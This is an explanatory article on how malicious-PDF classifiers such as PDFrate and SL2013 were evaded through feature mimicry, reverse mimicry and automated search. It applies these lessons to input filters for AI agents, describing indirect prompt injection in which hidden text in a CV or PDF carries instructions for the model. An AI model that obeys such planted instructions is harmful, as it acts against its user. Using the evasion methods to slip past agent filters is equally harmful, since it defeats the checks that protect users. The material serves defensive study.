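# Evasion of malicious-PDF classifiers by feature mimicry, and what it implies for input filters on AI agents that read documents

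## What are a malicious-document classifier and an input filter for an AI agent?

A malicious-document classifier is a program that decides whether a file, such as a PDF attached to an email, would harm the computer that opens it. An input filter does a related job for an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools, for example to send mail or edit files. The filter checks a document, or the text extracted from it, before the agent acts on it. From about 2012, researchers built PDF classifiers that caught more than 99% of malicious files in tests, but they and others soon got malicious files past such classifiers by making the files resemble harmless ones. That work is relevant to AI agents because they now read PDFs from strangers and rely on filters to check them.

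### How a PDF is built

Adobe introduced the Portable Document Format (PDF) in 1993 to make a page look the same on any computer. The first version offered little beyond text and simple graphics, but the format has since expanded beyond "digital paper", according to the *Glossary of PDF terms* from the PDF Association, the format's industry body. The association's version history (2023) lists actions and multimedia as additions in version 1.1 (1996), interactive forms in version 1.2 (also 1996) and JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages, in version 1.3 (2000).

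A PDF file has four parts. The header is a line that gives the version. The body holds numbered objects, each describing something such as a page, a font, an image or a script. Some of these objects hold bulky data in streams, which are usually compressed. The cross-reference table lists the position of each object in the file. The trailer, at the end, points to the document catalog, which is the root of the object hierarchy.

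*Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (Maiorca and Biggio, 2017) describes how a program reads a PDF. It starts with the trailer at the end of the file, finds the catalog, and follows references from object to object, looking up each object's position in the cross-reference table and decompressing data as it goes. One branch of this object tree leads to the pages and their text. Others lead to bookmarks, form fields, embedded files and scripts, much of which never appears on a page.

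Two features of the PDF format's design matter for evasion. First, software can edit a PDF by appending a new body, cross-reference table and trailer while leaving the old content in place, which is called an incremental update. Second, a file can contain objects that a PDF reader never visits. Adobe Reader ignores any object missing from the cross-reference table, but at least one well-known classifier counted such objects, so the two programs interpreted the same file differently.

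### Why a PDF can do harm

A PDF can start an action when someone opens it, run a script, or unpack another file. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) treats these abilities as only a first hint of malice, because so many harmless files use them. An order form, for example, may need a script to add up a column.

Scripts in a PDF normally run under restrictions, so an attacker usually also needs a bug in the reader program. An exploit is input that takes advantage of such a bug. A PDF from a 2013 case contained a malformed bitmap image. When the file was opened, Adobe Reader automatically decoded the image, wrote past the memory it had set aside for it, and then ran the attacker's code.

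In their survey, Maiorca and colleagues list 27 representative flaws in Adobe Reader, with identifiers from 2008 to 2018, for which working exploits existed. Fifteen depend on JavaScript, seven on Flash content and five on embedded files such as images and fonts. Nineteen date from 2008 to 2011. They consider PDF the most dangerous document type from 2010 to 2014, after which Microsoft Office files took its place.

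### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a file's contents without opening the file in a reader or running anything inside it. Dynamic analysis opens the file, or at least runs its scripts, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and records what happens.

Running the file has a clear advantage against obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of a script so that its purpose appears only when it runs. But it takes time and computing power, and malware can escape detection by delaying its harmful step until the observation ends. *PDF-Malware* (Fleury, Dubrunquez and Alouani, 2021) also points out that the harmful code in a document may work only in one reader, or one version of it, so a sandbox with the wrong reader records nothing of interest. To save time and computing power, most PDF detectors in the research literature are static classifiers, programs that label a file malicious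 or benign from its contents without opening or running it.

### From features to a verdict

A malicious-document classifier parses a file and measures properties called features, such as the number of fonts, the number of pages, and the presence of a script. In the notation of Maiorca and colleagues, feature extraction is a function φ that turns a file *z* into a list of numbers, *x* = φ(*z*). A learning algorithm uses many files labeled malicious or benign to fit a second function, *f*, which assigns each list a score *f*(*x*). The classifier labels a file malicious if its score is at or above a threshold, and benign otherwise.

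The classifier computes its score only from the feature values that φ produces, so two files with the same values receive the same score, even if one is harmless and the other takes over the computer.

Two rates describe how well a classifier does. Recall is the share of malicious items that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, provide convenient numbers from a filter that looks for instructions hidden in PDFs. Their test set held 973 PDFs with a hidden instruction, of which the filter caught 971 and missed 2, so recall was 971/973, or 99.8%. It also held 1,946 harmless PDFs, of which the filter flagged 78, a false positive rate of 4.0%. (All the files were synthetic one-page documents, so the figures say little about how the filter would do in an office.)

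Whether a 4% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 incoming documents are malicious. A filter with these rates would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 4,000 harmless documents, so only about one warning in 41 would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and about two warnings in three would be correct. Raising the classifier's threshold lowers the false positive rate but also causes it to miss some malicious files, so a recall figure means almost nothing without the false positive rate.

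### How a PDF reaches an agent

A language model does not open a PDF as Adobe Reader does. Other software converts the file first, and the model receives the result.

A user may upload the file or give the agent a link to it. A company may feed incoming invoices, contracts or job applications to the agent automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages that match a question, so the user may not have chosen the document.

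Conversion takes two main forms. A text extractor recovers the characters from the file's objects. A renderer draws each page as an image, and the model or a separate character-recognition program reads the words from it. Some services do both. According to *PDF support*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the system turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. Liu and Ming (2026) stress in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that drawing a page and extracting its text follow separate paths through the file, that the PDF standard does not require the two results to match, and that users do not ordinarily see the extracted text.

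The converted document is then added to the model's context, the material from which the model produces its next output. The context also contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. To take an action, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. A developer can place a check at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What a check can examine |
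|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The file comes in by upload, link, workflow or retrieval | The raw file: objects, fonts, positions, invisible text |
| Conversion | Software extracts text, renders pages, or both | The extracted text, alone or against the page image |
| Context | The document joins the developer's and user's instructions | The combined text, or the model's internal activity |
| Tool call | The model requests an action | The action, its target and the data it would send |

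An input filter works on the document or its text, mostly in the first two stages, and its position limits what it can find. Thienpreecha and Subramanian observe that most defences inspect text after extraction, when the evidence of how it was placed on the page, or whether a person could see it, has often been lost. A filter on the raw file still has that evidence but must handle the full complexity of the format. Checks on tool calls are a separate safeguard that can limit the damage even when the filter misses the attack.

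### Indirect prompt injection

These filters are meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this is possible because generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can try to instruct the model. The attacker in a direct prompt injection is the person typing to the model, whereas the attacker in an indirect one is a third party who may have no access to the system, and the user is often the victim.

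In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text with an instruction to approve the application. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden instruction. The result in this case is a bad shortlist. If the model can also use tools, David C argues, the developer should assume that an attacker could do the worst that direct access to those tools would allow.

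### Two different harms

A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the reader program, such as a programming error that makes it execute code when it should draw an image. The vendor can fix the error, after which the file is harmless to anyone who has installed the update. Adobe also removed some dangerous features. For example, later versions of Reader blocked PDFs from launching executable programs. A classifier protects people until a fix exists and they have installed it, which can take a long time.

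A planted instruction needs no such flaw, because it uses the same ability to follow written instructions that lets the model summarize a document when the user asks. David C compares prompt injection to buffer overflows (writing past reserved memory, as in the bitmap case) and to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can fix the cause of both by enforcing a separation between data and instructions. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training a model to give priority to its user's instructions helps, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

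Exploits and planted instructions also leave different traces in a file. A PDF exploit usually needs a script, an embedded file or a malformed stream, all of which a static classifier can measure. A planted instruction may be just a sentence in the text of a file with no script or attachment, so a malware scanner would have no basis for flagging it.

### What the attacker knows

A test result for a classifier or filter means little unless we know what the attacker knew. Maiorca and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker may have learned: the training data, the features, and the classification function, including the algorithm and its fitted parameters.

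A white-box attacker knows all three. Such attackers are rare in practice, but testing against them gives a lower bound on the system's performance. A gray-box attacker knows only some of this, typically the features. That is often enough to collect similar files, train a substitute classifier on them and practice evading it. A black-box attacker can at most submit files and see the replies. NIST distinguishes replies that include a score from those that give only a verdict of malicious or benign. A score is much more useful to the attacker because it shows whether a change brought the file closer to the threshold, even when the verdict stays the same. Some attackers get no reply and must work from a general idea of what harmless files look like.

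Maiorca and colleagues caution that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows what the system is for and roughly what sort of change might fool it. The same is true of attackers who target agents. The attacker in Liu and Ming's study controls only the PDF and has no access to the model, its standing instructions or the conversion software. By contrast, a developer who publishes a filter for anyone to download gives every attacker nearly white-box knowledge of it.

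Attackers at nearly every level of this scale targeted PDF classifiers, and researchers recorded which defences failed and what trade-offs the others required. How much of that experience applies to filters for AI agents, and where does it stop applying because an agent interprets a document that a PDF reader would only parse?

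## What did malicious-PDF classifiers measure, and why did they score so well?

Most research on PDF malware goes back to two static classifiers. PDFrate, from 2012, counts and locates items in the raw bytes of a file. SL2013, from 2013, records which branches the file's object tree has, and its designers later revised it as Hidost. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that newer detectors still mostly use features from one or the other. Both designs measure what the file around any exploit looks like, not the exploit itself. This explains their high scores and much of their later trouble.

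### PDFrate: counts and positions

Work on the PDFrate detector began in 2009, according to the blog post *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012). Attackers were then sending chosen victims PDFs that exploited a series of unknown flaws, so a useful detector could not depend on knowing the flaw. In *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, Smutz and Stavrou (2012) chose 202 features that describe a document in general terms, such as the number of fonts, the number of characters in the title, the total pixels in all images, and the position of the last layout box. They avoided features specific to one exploit or attacker. For example, PDFrate records the length of the author's name but not the name itself.

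PDFrate searches a file's raw bytes for patterns, such as the marker that introduces a font, and counts the matches. The counts can be wrong, since a file with incremental updates may appear to have more objects than a PDF reader would use, but the same file always yields the same numbers. Because PDFrate does not parse the file, it can handle malformed files on which a proper parser would fail. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) points out that pattern matching misses anything inside a compressed stream of objects, and that the features depend on each other. A longer author name makes the file larger and can shift the recorded positions of unrelated items, so an attacker cannot easily set one feature at a time.

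PDFrate feeds the 202 numbers to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which classifies the file through a series of tests on single features. The learning algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the training files and, at every branching, picks the best test from 43 randomly chosen features. The score is the share of trees that output "malicious", and a file is normally classified as malicious if its score is above one half.

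Smutz and Stavrou trained the forest on 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files. In cross-validation, where the algorithm trains on part of the data and classifies the rest, it caught 4,990 of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 benign ones. They then ran it on 100,000 PDFs, nearly all from about six days of traffic on a university network. It caught all 297 malicious files and wrongly flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.24%. Of its 540 warnings, 55% were correct.

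### SL2013 and Hidost: paths in the object tree

SL2013 does parse the file. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) defines a structural path as the sequence of names leading from the document catalog to a single value. For example, the catalog's Pages entry leads to an object with a Count entry, so one path is /Pages/Count. References in a PDF can form loops, so SL2013 takes the shortest route to each object and visits it only once.

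The designers found over 9 million different paths in 658,763 files. They kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files and turned each into a feature that is 1 if a file has the path and 0 if not. The feature doesn't depend on how often the path occurs in the file or what lies at the end of it.

A support vector machine then compares the file with selected training files, called support vectors. With the radial basis function that SL2013 uses, the score is

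*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) − ρ

where *x*ᵢ is a support vector, *y*ᵢ is +1 if that file is malicious and −1 if it is benign, αᵢ is a weight that the algorithm learns, and ρ is a constant. A positive score means "malicious". Since every feature is 0 or 1, the squared distance ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² is simply the number of paths that one file has and the other lacks. With the designers' value of γ, 0.0025, a training file that differs in 100 paths keeps 78% of its weight, and one that differs in 1,000 keeps 8%. The classifier thus asks whether a file's skeleton is closer to those of known malicious files or known benign ones.

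In the main laboratory test, SL2013 caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files (99.9%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 benign ones (0.011%). It found more of the malicious files than any of the 43 antivirus engines then running on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many engines at once. But the labels came from those same engines. A VirusTotal file counted as malicious if at least five engines flagged it and as benign if none did. The designers discarded files flagged by one to four engines, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

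SL2013 did worse in a ten-week trial. Each week the designers retrained it on the previous four weeks of files and tested it on the new ones. Its recall was 87.1%, compared with 92.8% for the best antivirus engine, although SL2013 did better in seven of the ten weeks. Many of the missed files came from one week, when someone submitted 1,842 files that differed in their bytes but had exactly the same paths. SL2013 could not distinguish them and labeled them all benign. A related group of 2,595 files had 11 more paths, most of them typical of malware, and SL2013 would have flagged those files.

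Šrndić and Laskov (2016), in *Hidost*, addressed a weakness of the path list. PDF allows software to invent some names, so a font called F1 and a font called F42 produce different paths with the same meaning. SL2013 treated them as unrelated features and ignored any path outside its list, which left blind spots. Hidost merges equivalent paths. In a repeat of the ten-week trial, this cut the average number of features from 10,412 to 1,237 and roughly halved the turnover in the feature list from week to week. Detection itself hardly changed. The version that Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested has 961 features. (Some later papers call the 2013 classifier Hidost too, which makes their results easy to misread.)

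### The Contagio collection

PDFrate's 10,000 training files came from Contagio, a public malware archive that offers sorted collections for testing detectors: attachments from targeted email attacks, PDFs from web exploits, and harmless PDFs. Few other sources had as many labeled files, and Contagio became the standard benchmark.

The number of files overstates their variety. Smutz and Stavrou grouped the malicious files by the names that five antivirus scanners gave them. The 4,802 files from indiscriminate attacks fell into 812 variants. In the campus test, 286 such files fell into 31 variants, 6 of which were also in the training set. The perfect recall on campus was therefore a real success on new malware, but it covered a few dozen kinds rather than 297.

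A public training set also helps the attacker. The PDFrate website listed the files used to train the classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov found all but one of them when they rebuilt it for their 2014 study. PDFrate's designers had documented only 135 of its 202 features, but a copy trained on the files they found, using those 135 features, performed almost as well as the original.

### Why the scores were so high

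A PDF exploit needs very little document around it. Smutz and Stavrou describe many malicious files as "truly Spartan", and Fleury and colleagues observed that the infected files in Contagio tend to hold little besides the payload. Real documents have fonts, images, metadata and a page count. According to Šrndić and Laskov, malware authors left out metadata to keep files small, and many malicious files were so badly formed that they lacked even /Pages/Count. These omissions are a side effect of how people produced malware at the time and don't make a file dangerous. SL2013's designers set out to classify files by the "side-effects" of malicious content, and were surprised at how well it worked.

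Side effects were also easier to measure than the cause. PJScan, an earlier detector, extracted the JavaScript from a PDF and classified the script. When Smutz and Stavrou ran PJScan on their campus files, it caught 3% of the malicious ones, mainly because it could not find scripts that attackers had put in unusual places. PDFrate avoided this problem because it could classify a PDF without finding the script.

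Many side effects also carried overlapping information. When Smutz and Stavrou removed the six most informative features, the error rate rose only from 0.14% to 0.29%.

Such a classifier works as long as new malware resembles old malware. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, call this the stationarity assumption and warn that a classifier may learn "superficial artifacts of the training data" that have no necessary connection with harm. In 2012 the assumption was roughly true. The common defence was an antivirus signature, which matches particular byte sequences. An attacker could defeat it by scrambling the script and leaving the rest of the file bare, so hardly anyone had a reason to add fonts or a believable title. Smutz and Stavrou did find some malicious files with a lot of ordinary content, perhaps because the attacker had started from a real document. PDFrate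 still caught them, but they had not been designed to evade it.

The definition of "malicious" also made the task easier. For PDFrate, Smutz and Stavrou counted a file as malicious only if it exploited a software flaw and ran code. They counted it as benign if its text merely told the reader to do something harmful, such as wire money. A file containing instructions planted for an AI agent would also have counted as benign.

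### The designers' own robustness tests

Both teams expected attackers to respond and tried to simulate their response. Smutz and Stavrou took PDFrate's six most informative features and replaced their values in malicious files with random draws from normal distributions that had the means and spreads of the benign files. Changing the font count alone raised the error rate from 0.14% to 12.3%, and changing all six features raised it to 22.3%. Half the test files were malicious and only those were changed, so with all six features changed, PDFrate missed about 45% of the malicious files. Smutz and Stavrou still called PDFrate resilient to mimicry, because adding similarly altered examples to the training data lowered the error rate again.

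In this feature-space attack, the researchers changed feature values rather than the PDFs themselves, and they acknowledged that some of the combinations might be illogical. This made the simulated attacker stronger than a real one, who has to produce a PDF that still works. It was much weaker in other ways, because it left 196 features alone and did not react when the defender retrained.

SL2013's designers gave their attacker complete knowledge of the classifier but allowed it only to add content, because removing anything might break the exploit. They found that one added feature could defeat a decision tree, and advised against using single trees for security. Against the support vector machine, they tried what they called "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack". They took the file that the classifier scored as most clearly benign and copied all its features into the feature lists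 of 5,000 malicious files. A simpler, linear version of the classifier fell to about 50% accuracy. The version with the radial basis function missed only two more files than before, 30 instead of 28.

The designers had no rigorous explanation for this. They guessed that the nonlinear function hid the "true" features from the attacker, and suggested that easily interpreted classifiers may be easy to evade. Early in 2016, Xu and colleagues repeated the figure as the reported evidence of SL2013's robustness.

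Šrndić and Laskov retracted this result after they tried to reproduce the experiment for the Hidost paper and found an error in their code. The program had imitated the most benign-looking file in the malicious set, so the disguised files still looked like malware. With the correct target, accuracy fell to 50%. The paper does not specify what this figure covers. If it covers the whole test set, half of which was benign, nearly every malicious file got through. If it covers only the malicious files, half of them did. Either way, the radial basis function gave no visible advantage over the linear classifier, and the theory about hidden features lost its main evidence.

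Even the corrected test assumed that an attacker can only add content to a file. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption a mistake, and their own attack on real files also deleted and replaced content.

### PDF malware detection in 2025 and 2026

Much current work resembles PDFrate. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (Jaiswal and Granmo, 2026) uses about 40 simple features, such as file size and the number of JavaScript markers, with an algorithm that learns readable logical rules. Its data are newer, with malicious files submitted to VirusTotal from 2017 to 2025 and benign files from a web crawler. The classifier reached 98.0% accuracy, with 93.0% recall and a 1.1% false positive rate, but labeling every file benign would have given about 86% accuracy. The paper reports no evasion test.

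Repetition is still a problem. When Jaiswal and Granmo removed duplicates, the number of malicious files fell from 11,102 to 2,222, while the number of benign files hardly changed. *PDFInspect* (2026) combines several malware repositories, removes duplicates by comparing file hashes, and standardizes features so that the classifier relies less on superficial formatting. But comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it would have kept all 1,842 files that SL2013 could not tell apart.

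Researchers have also built harder test sets, such as Evasive-PDFMal2022. According to *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), its creators reported 98.69% accuracy on it with 37 static features, against 99.89% on Contagio. Liu and colleagues measured a larger drop by training classifiers on Contagio and testing them on about 45,000 newer files. Their classifier translates each PDF object into a line-by-line description, uses a language model to turn the description into numbers, and analyzes the network of references between objects. They compared it with two older classifiers that other researchers had hardened against evasion.

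| Classifier, trained on Contagio | Accuracy, Contagio | Accuracy, newer files | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, language model trained on both collections | 99.93% | 96.62% | 0.07% | 4.77% |
| Liu and colleagues, language model trained on Contagio only | 99.90% | 94.40% | 0.11% | 8.60% |
| Hardened with robustness guarantees | 99.15% | 85.15% | 1.89% | 25.28% |
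| Hardened with conserved features | 97.58% | 92.04% | 4.96% | 12.59% |

Recall stayed near 97% or above for all four. Performance fell because they flagged ordinary documents as malicious, such as bills, books and interactive forms that did not resemble the benign half of Contagio. The best result in the table still had nearly 5% false positives, and it came from a language model that had already seen unlabeled files from the newer collection.

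Liu and colleagues tested evasion with three feature-space attacks and a fourth attack, reverse mimicry. For reverse mimicry, they inserted malicious content into benign PDFs and confirmed in a sandbox that the files still did harm. Their best classifier caught all of these files, while the version whose language model had trained only on Contagio caught 42%. The perfect score is impressive, but reverse mimicry does not depend on the classifier it targets, so none of the working files were adapted to this defence. The attacks that were adapted changed only the classifier's internal representation of a file.

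## How were PDF classifiers evaded, and what did the attacker need to know?

Disguising an attack as normal activity predates PDF classifiers. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that record an application's requests to the operating system, learn which short sequences occur in normal use, and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. An attacker who had taken control of the application could fit the harmful requests into a sequence the detector accepted as normal, if necessary by padding it with requests that had no effect. Almost any type of request could serve as padding. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack and used it to get an existing exploit past a working detector. They expected the problem to get worse as a detector became widely used, because attackers would have more reason to study it.

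Spammers could similarly evade filters by adding words that are common in legitimate email, as Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) describes. Extra words do little damage to spam, since a person can still read the advertisement. A malicious PDF is easier to break because it has to make a particular program fail in a particular way. A careless change can produce a file that passes the classifier but no longer carries out the attack.

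### Attacks on feature values

In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues treated evasion as an optimization problem. Their target was Slayer, a static classifier that counts keywords in a PDF's objects. As Maiorca and colleagues explain in their survey, the attack searches for a list of feature values *x*′ that minimizes

*f*(*x*′) − λ*g*(*x*′)

where *f* is the classifier's score, *g* measures how closely *x*′ resembles benign files, and λ sets how much the resemblance matters. The attacker may add keywords but not remove any, and may add only a limited number.

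An attacker with full knowledge of Slayer could evade a linear version of it by adding fewer than ten keywords. When the attacker knew only the features and practiced on a substitute classifier, most versions of Slayer failed after 30 to 40 keywords were added. The nonlinear versions failed too, which contradicted what SL2013's designers had concluded about nonlinear classifiers that same year.

None of this produced a PDF. After finding a promising *x*′, an attacker still needs a file *z*′ that has those feature values, φ(*z*′) = *x*′, and still does harm, and such a file may not exist. Of the eleven evasion studies from 2012 to 2019 that the survey lists, four changed only feature values. Only one of the eleven produced real files before 2014, and it used a much simpler method.

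### Reverse mimicry

*Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced reverse mimicry, in which the attacker inserts malicious content into a harmless PDF. An ordinary document already has the fonts, pages and metadata that a structural classifier associates with harmless files, and a small addition changes few of these features. The attacker needs a document that the classifier is likely to accept, but doesn't need to know how the classifier works. As *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out, an attacker can therefore use the same strategy against every model.

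Reverse mimicry got past PDFrate in a small experiment. Maiorca and Biggio later ran a larger one, using 500 harmless PDFs with an added script, 500 with an added executable program, and 500 with an entire malicious PDF embedded. No detector handled all three. PDFrate, Hidost and a newer version of Slayer detected the executables well, because embedding a program adds distinctive keywords. They did poorly on the scripts, since plenty of harmless documents contain scripts too. PJScan, which examines the script itself, did better on those but could fail when the harmless document already had scripts. Only the newer Slayer was effective against the embedded PDFs, because it extracted each one and analyzed it separately.

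The files again varied less than their number suggests. All 500 files in the script group carried the same malicious code, so they tested the classifiers on many documents but only one attack. Only 376 of them showed malicious behavior when Tong and colleagues opened them in their own sandbox. The other 124 may have needed a different version of the reader, or may never have worked. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports a similar problem with the researchers' own version of the attack, in which some payloads stopped working because they depended on objects that the tool had not carried over. Reverse mimicry requires little knowledge of the classifier, but it requires a payload that still works after being moved to another document. Xu and colleagues considered the hand-made attack of 2013 suitable only for simple payloads.

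### A test on the live PDFrate service

PDFrate was also a public website where anyone could upload a PDF and see its score. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov tried to lower the scores of 100 malicious PDFs. These were hard cases for an attacker, because PDFrate had been trained on them as malicious examples and gave 97 of them a score of 100%.

Šrndić and Laskov knew 135 of the 202 features and could alter 68. They could set 35 of these freely but could only increase the other 33, which included the numbers of fonts and pages. They made these changes by adding content that affected the detector's features but that PDF readers ignored. The exploits therefore stayed intact, which they confirmed with Wepawet, an online analysis service.

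"Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier" tested two attacks on PDFrate, which uses a random forest to detect malicious PDFs. In the mimicry attack, the attacker changed a malicious file so that its feature values matched those of a harmless file as closely as possible. The other attack used a version of Biggio's optimization, which needs a score that changes smoothly. A random forest's score doesn't, so the attacker ran the optimization against a substitute support vector machine. The tests varied how much the attacker knew about PDFrate's training data and learning algorithm. The attacker prepared the files offline and uploaded only the finished versions to PDFrate.

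When the attacker knew only the features, mimicry lowered PDFrate's median score to about 42%, and the optimized attack lowered it to about 34%. When the attacker also knew the training data and the algorithm, mimicry lowered the median to 28%. In every setting except the weakest, at least three quarters of the files scored below PDFrate's usual threshold of 50%.

The extra knowledge thus improved the best result by only about six percentage points. This small gain is more surprising because the substitute classifier, though good enough to guide the attack, was poor. Šrndić and Laskov didn't have PDFrate's training files, so they trained the substitute on a different collection, and it classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly.

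Knowing the training data helped the attacker mainly by making PDFrate's scores easier to predict. A copy of PDFrate trained on other files gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, but the real PDFrate gave the same files 37%. A copy trained on PDFrate's own training data predicted a median of 29%, and the real median was 28%. An attacker who gets only one chance to send a file might value this accuracy more than a slightly lower score.

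Šrndić and Laskov also checked whether a simulated attack predicts what happens with real files. They repeated the feature-space attack by PDFrate's designers, with ten features instead of six, and found a similar drop in accuracy. But when they tried to build PDFs with the simulated feature values, the attack hardly worked. They could alter only five of the ten features, and changing one also changed others. The attack was therefore less effective than the simulation suggested, and the simulation did not include the more effective strategy of changing dozens of features at once.

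The test's obvious weakness was that it relied on a difference between how PDFrate and a PDF reader interpret a file. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that their changes were easy to spot for anyone who knew what to look for. Maiorca and colleagues note that the designers could have stopped this version of the attack by making PDFrate read files as Adobe Reader does. That is difficult to do. According to the same survey, Curtis Carmony and colleagues found in 2016 that they could evade every parser they examined through bugs, omissions or ambiguities. Still, a better parser would have been enough if parsing had been PDFrate's only problem.

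### Automated search

In 2016, Xu and colleagues evaded PDFrate without relying on any parsing flaw. Their attacker can submit any number of files and see the scores, but knows only roughly which features the classifier uses. Their evolutionary method randomly adds, deletes or replaces objects in a malicious PDF, taking new material from three harmless PDFs. It then repeats the process on the most promising altered files.

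Most random changes to a working exploit are useless or destructive, so the method needs a way to discard broken files. Xu and colleagues opened each altered file in a sandbox with an old version of Adobe Reader and checked whether it still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. They rejected Wepawet because it could detect malicious code without confirming that a PDF reader would run it.

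The search found an evasive version of each of the 500 test files for both SL2013 and a copy of PDFrate built from its 135 documented features. On a single desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for SL2013, mostly spent in the sandbox. The search became faster over time because a series of changes that worked for one file often worked for others. Against PDFrate, inserting a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files. The longest successful series had 354 changes.

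### How 10,980 files became 500

The perfect success rate applies only to the malicious PDFs in Contagio that Xu and colleagues' method could change and test.

| Selection step | Files left |
|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs in Contagio | 10,980 |
| Wepawet found code that uses the network | 9,688 |
| The sandbox observed network activity | 1,414 |
| Unique files that still worked after the software rewrote them | 1,384 |
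| PDFrate classified them as malicious | 1,378 |
| SL2013 also classified them as malicious | 500 |

The sandbox removed by far the most files. It ran only one version of Reader, some malware may have detected that it was in a sandbox, and the simulated internet connection was imperfect. Xu and colleagues argue that a real attacker's chances can't be judged from these losses, because malware authors can build a test for the specific harm they intend. This convincingly answers the claim that evasion is impractical, but it doesn't show that the method would have worked on all of Contagio. The 500 files were also not very diverse, since all of them exploited one of two flaws in Adobe Reader, with identifiers from 2007 and 2009.

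SL2013, in the last row of the table, caught only 502 of the 1,384 working files before anyone had tried to disguise them, although its designers had reported laboratory accuracy of over 99.9%.

### A correction to the result for SL2013

Tong and colleagues later found a bug in the feature-extraction code that Xu and colleagues had used, which made the software evaluate files with the wrong feature values. With the bug fixed, the search failed to find an evasive version of 16 out of 100 test files, so SL2013's robustness to this attack was 16%, compared with the 0% that the original study reported. The bug may also have contributed to SL2013's poor results in the selection of the 500 files.

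Tong and colleagues trained SL2013 on files from Contagio, while Xu and colleagues had used a model supplied by the designers, so the training data may account for some of the difference. Still, 84 of the 100 files got through. Hidost, the revised version of SL2013, did worse, with a robustness of 2%. A copy of PDFrate that used a support vector machine instead of the random forest also had a robustness of 2%.

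The correction therefore doesn't change the main conclusion, but it weakens the evidence for the finer details that Xu and colleagues reported about SL2013, such as which structural paths mattered and how many changes evasion took. It doesn't affect their results for PDFrate.

### Why 70 fonts made a file look harmless

Xu and colleagues described one evasion of PDFrate in detail. The original malicious file scored 0.998 because nearly all of the decision trees classified it as malicious. After the search had inserted several pages from a harmless PDF, the file scored 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, but still did the same harm.

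To find out which features lowered the score, they changed them one at a time. Starting from the original file's feature values, they replaced one with its value from the evasive file and recorded how far the score fell. They then started from the evasive file's values, restored one to its original value, and recorded how far the score rose.

| Feature | Original file | Evasive file | Fall when changed alone | Rise when restored alone |
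|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 70 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Streams | 4 | 74 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| File size in bytes | 36,028 | 503,739 | −0.001 | 0.005 |
| Pages | 1 | 68 | −0.004 | 0.004 |

The font count had the largest effect in both directions. With no fonts but all its other changes, the evasive file would have scored about 0.82, and PDFrate would have caught it. But changing only the font count would not have been enough, because the original file with 70 fonts would still have scored about 0.88. In a random forest, many trees test several features in succession, so a tree may change its output only if the font count and another feature have both changed.

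The table also shows that a large change in a feature does not always matter. Increasing the file to 14 times its original size and from 1 page to 68 had almost no effect on the score.

The exploit didn't use any fonts, so the original file had none. Most malicious files in the training data also lacked fonts because their creators were, as Xu and colleagues put it, "too lazy to insert any text". The random forest had learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malware, but an attacker could add fonts without changing the exploit.

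### Taking things out

The font example is feature mimicry by addition. The search could also delete and replace objects. Xu and colleagues found cases of construct avoidance, in which an attacker removes or replaces the elements that a detector flags.

The clearest case involves a keyword that normally accompanies JavaScript in a PDF. PDFrate counts this keyword, but it is optional, and Adobe Reader ran the script without it. A script-based exploit could therefore still work with a lower count, and the count fell in 10,728 of the 16,985 evasive files that the search produced against PDFrate.

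Of the 2,859 files that evaded SL2013, 2,077 combined additions with deletions, 761 used only additions, and 21 used only deletions. The bug makes the exact numbers doubtful, but they suggest that deletion was mostly useful when combined with additions, and that a robustness test that allows only additions leaves out much of what an attacker can do.

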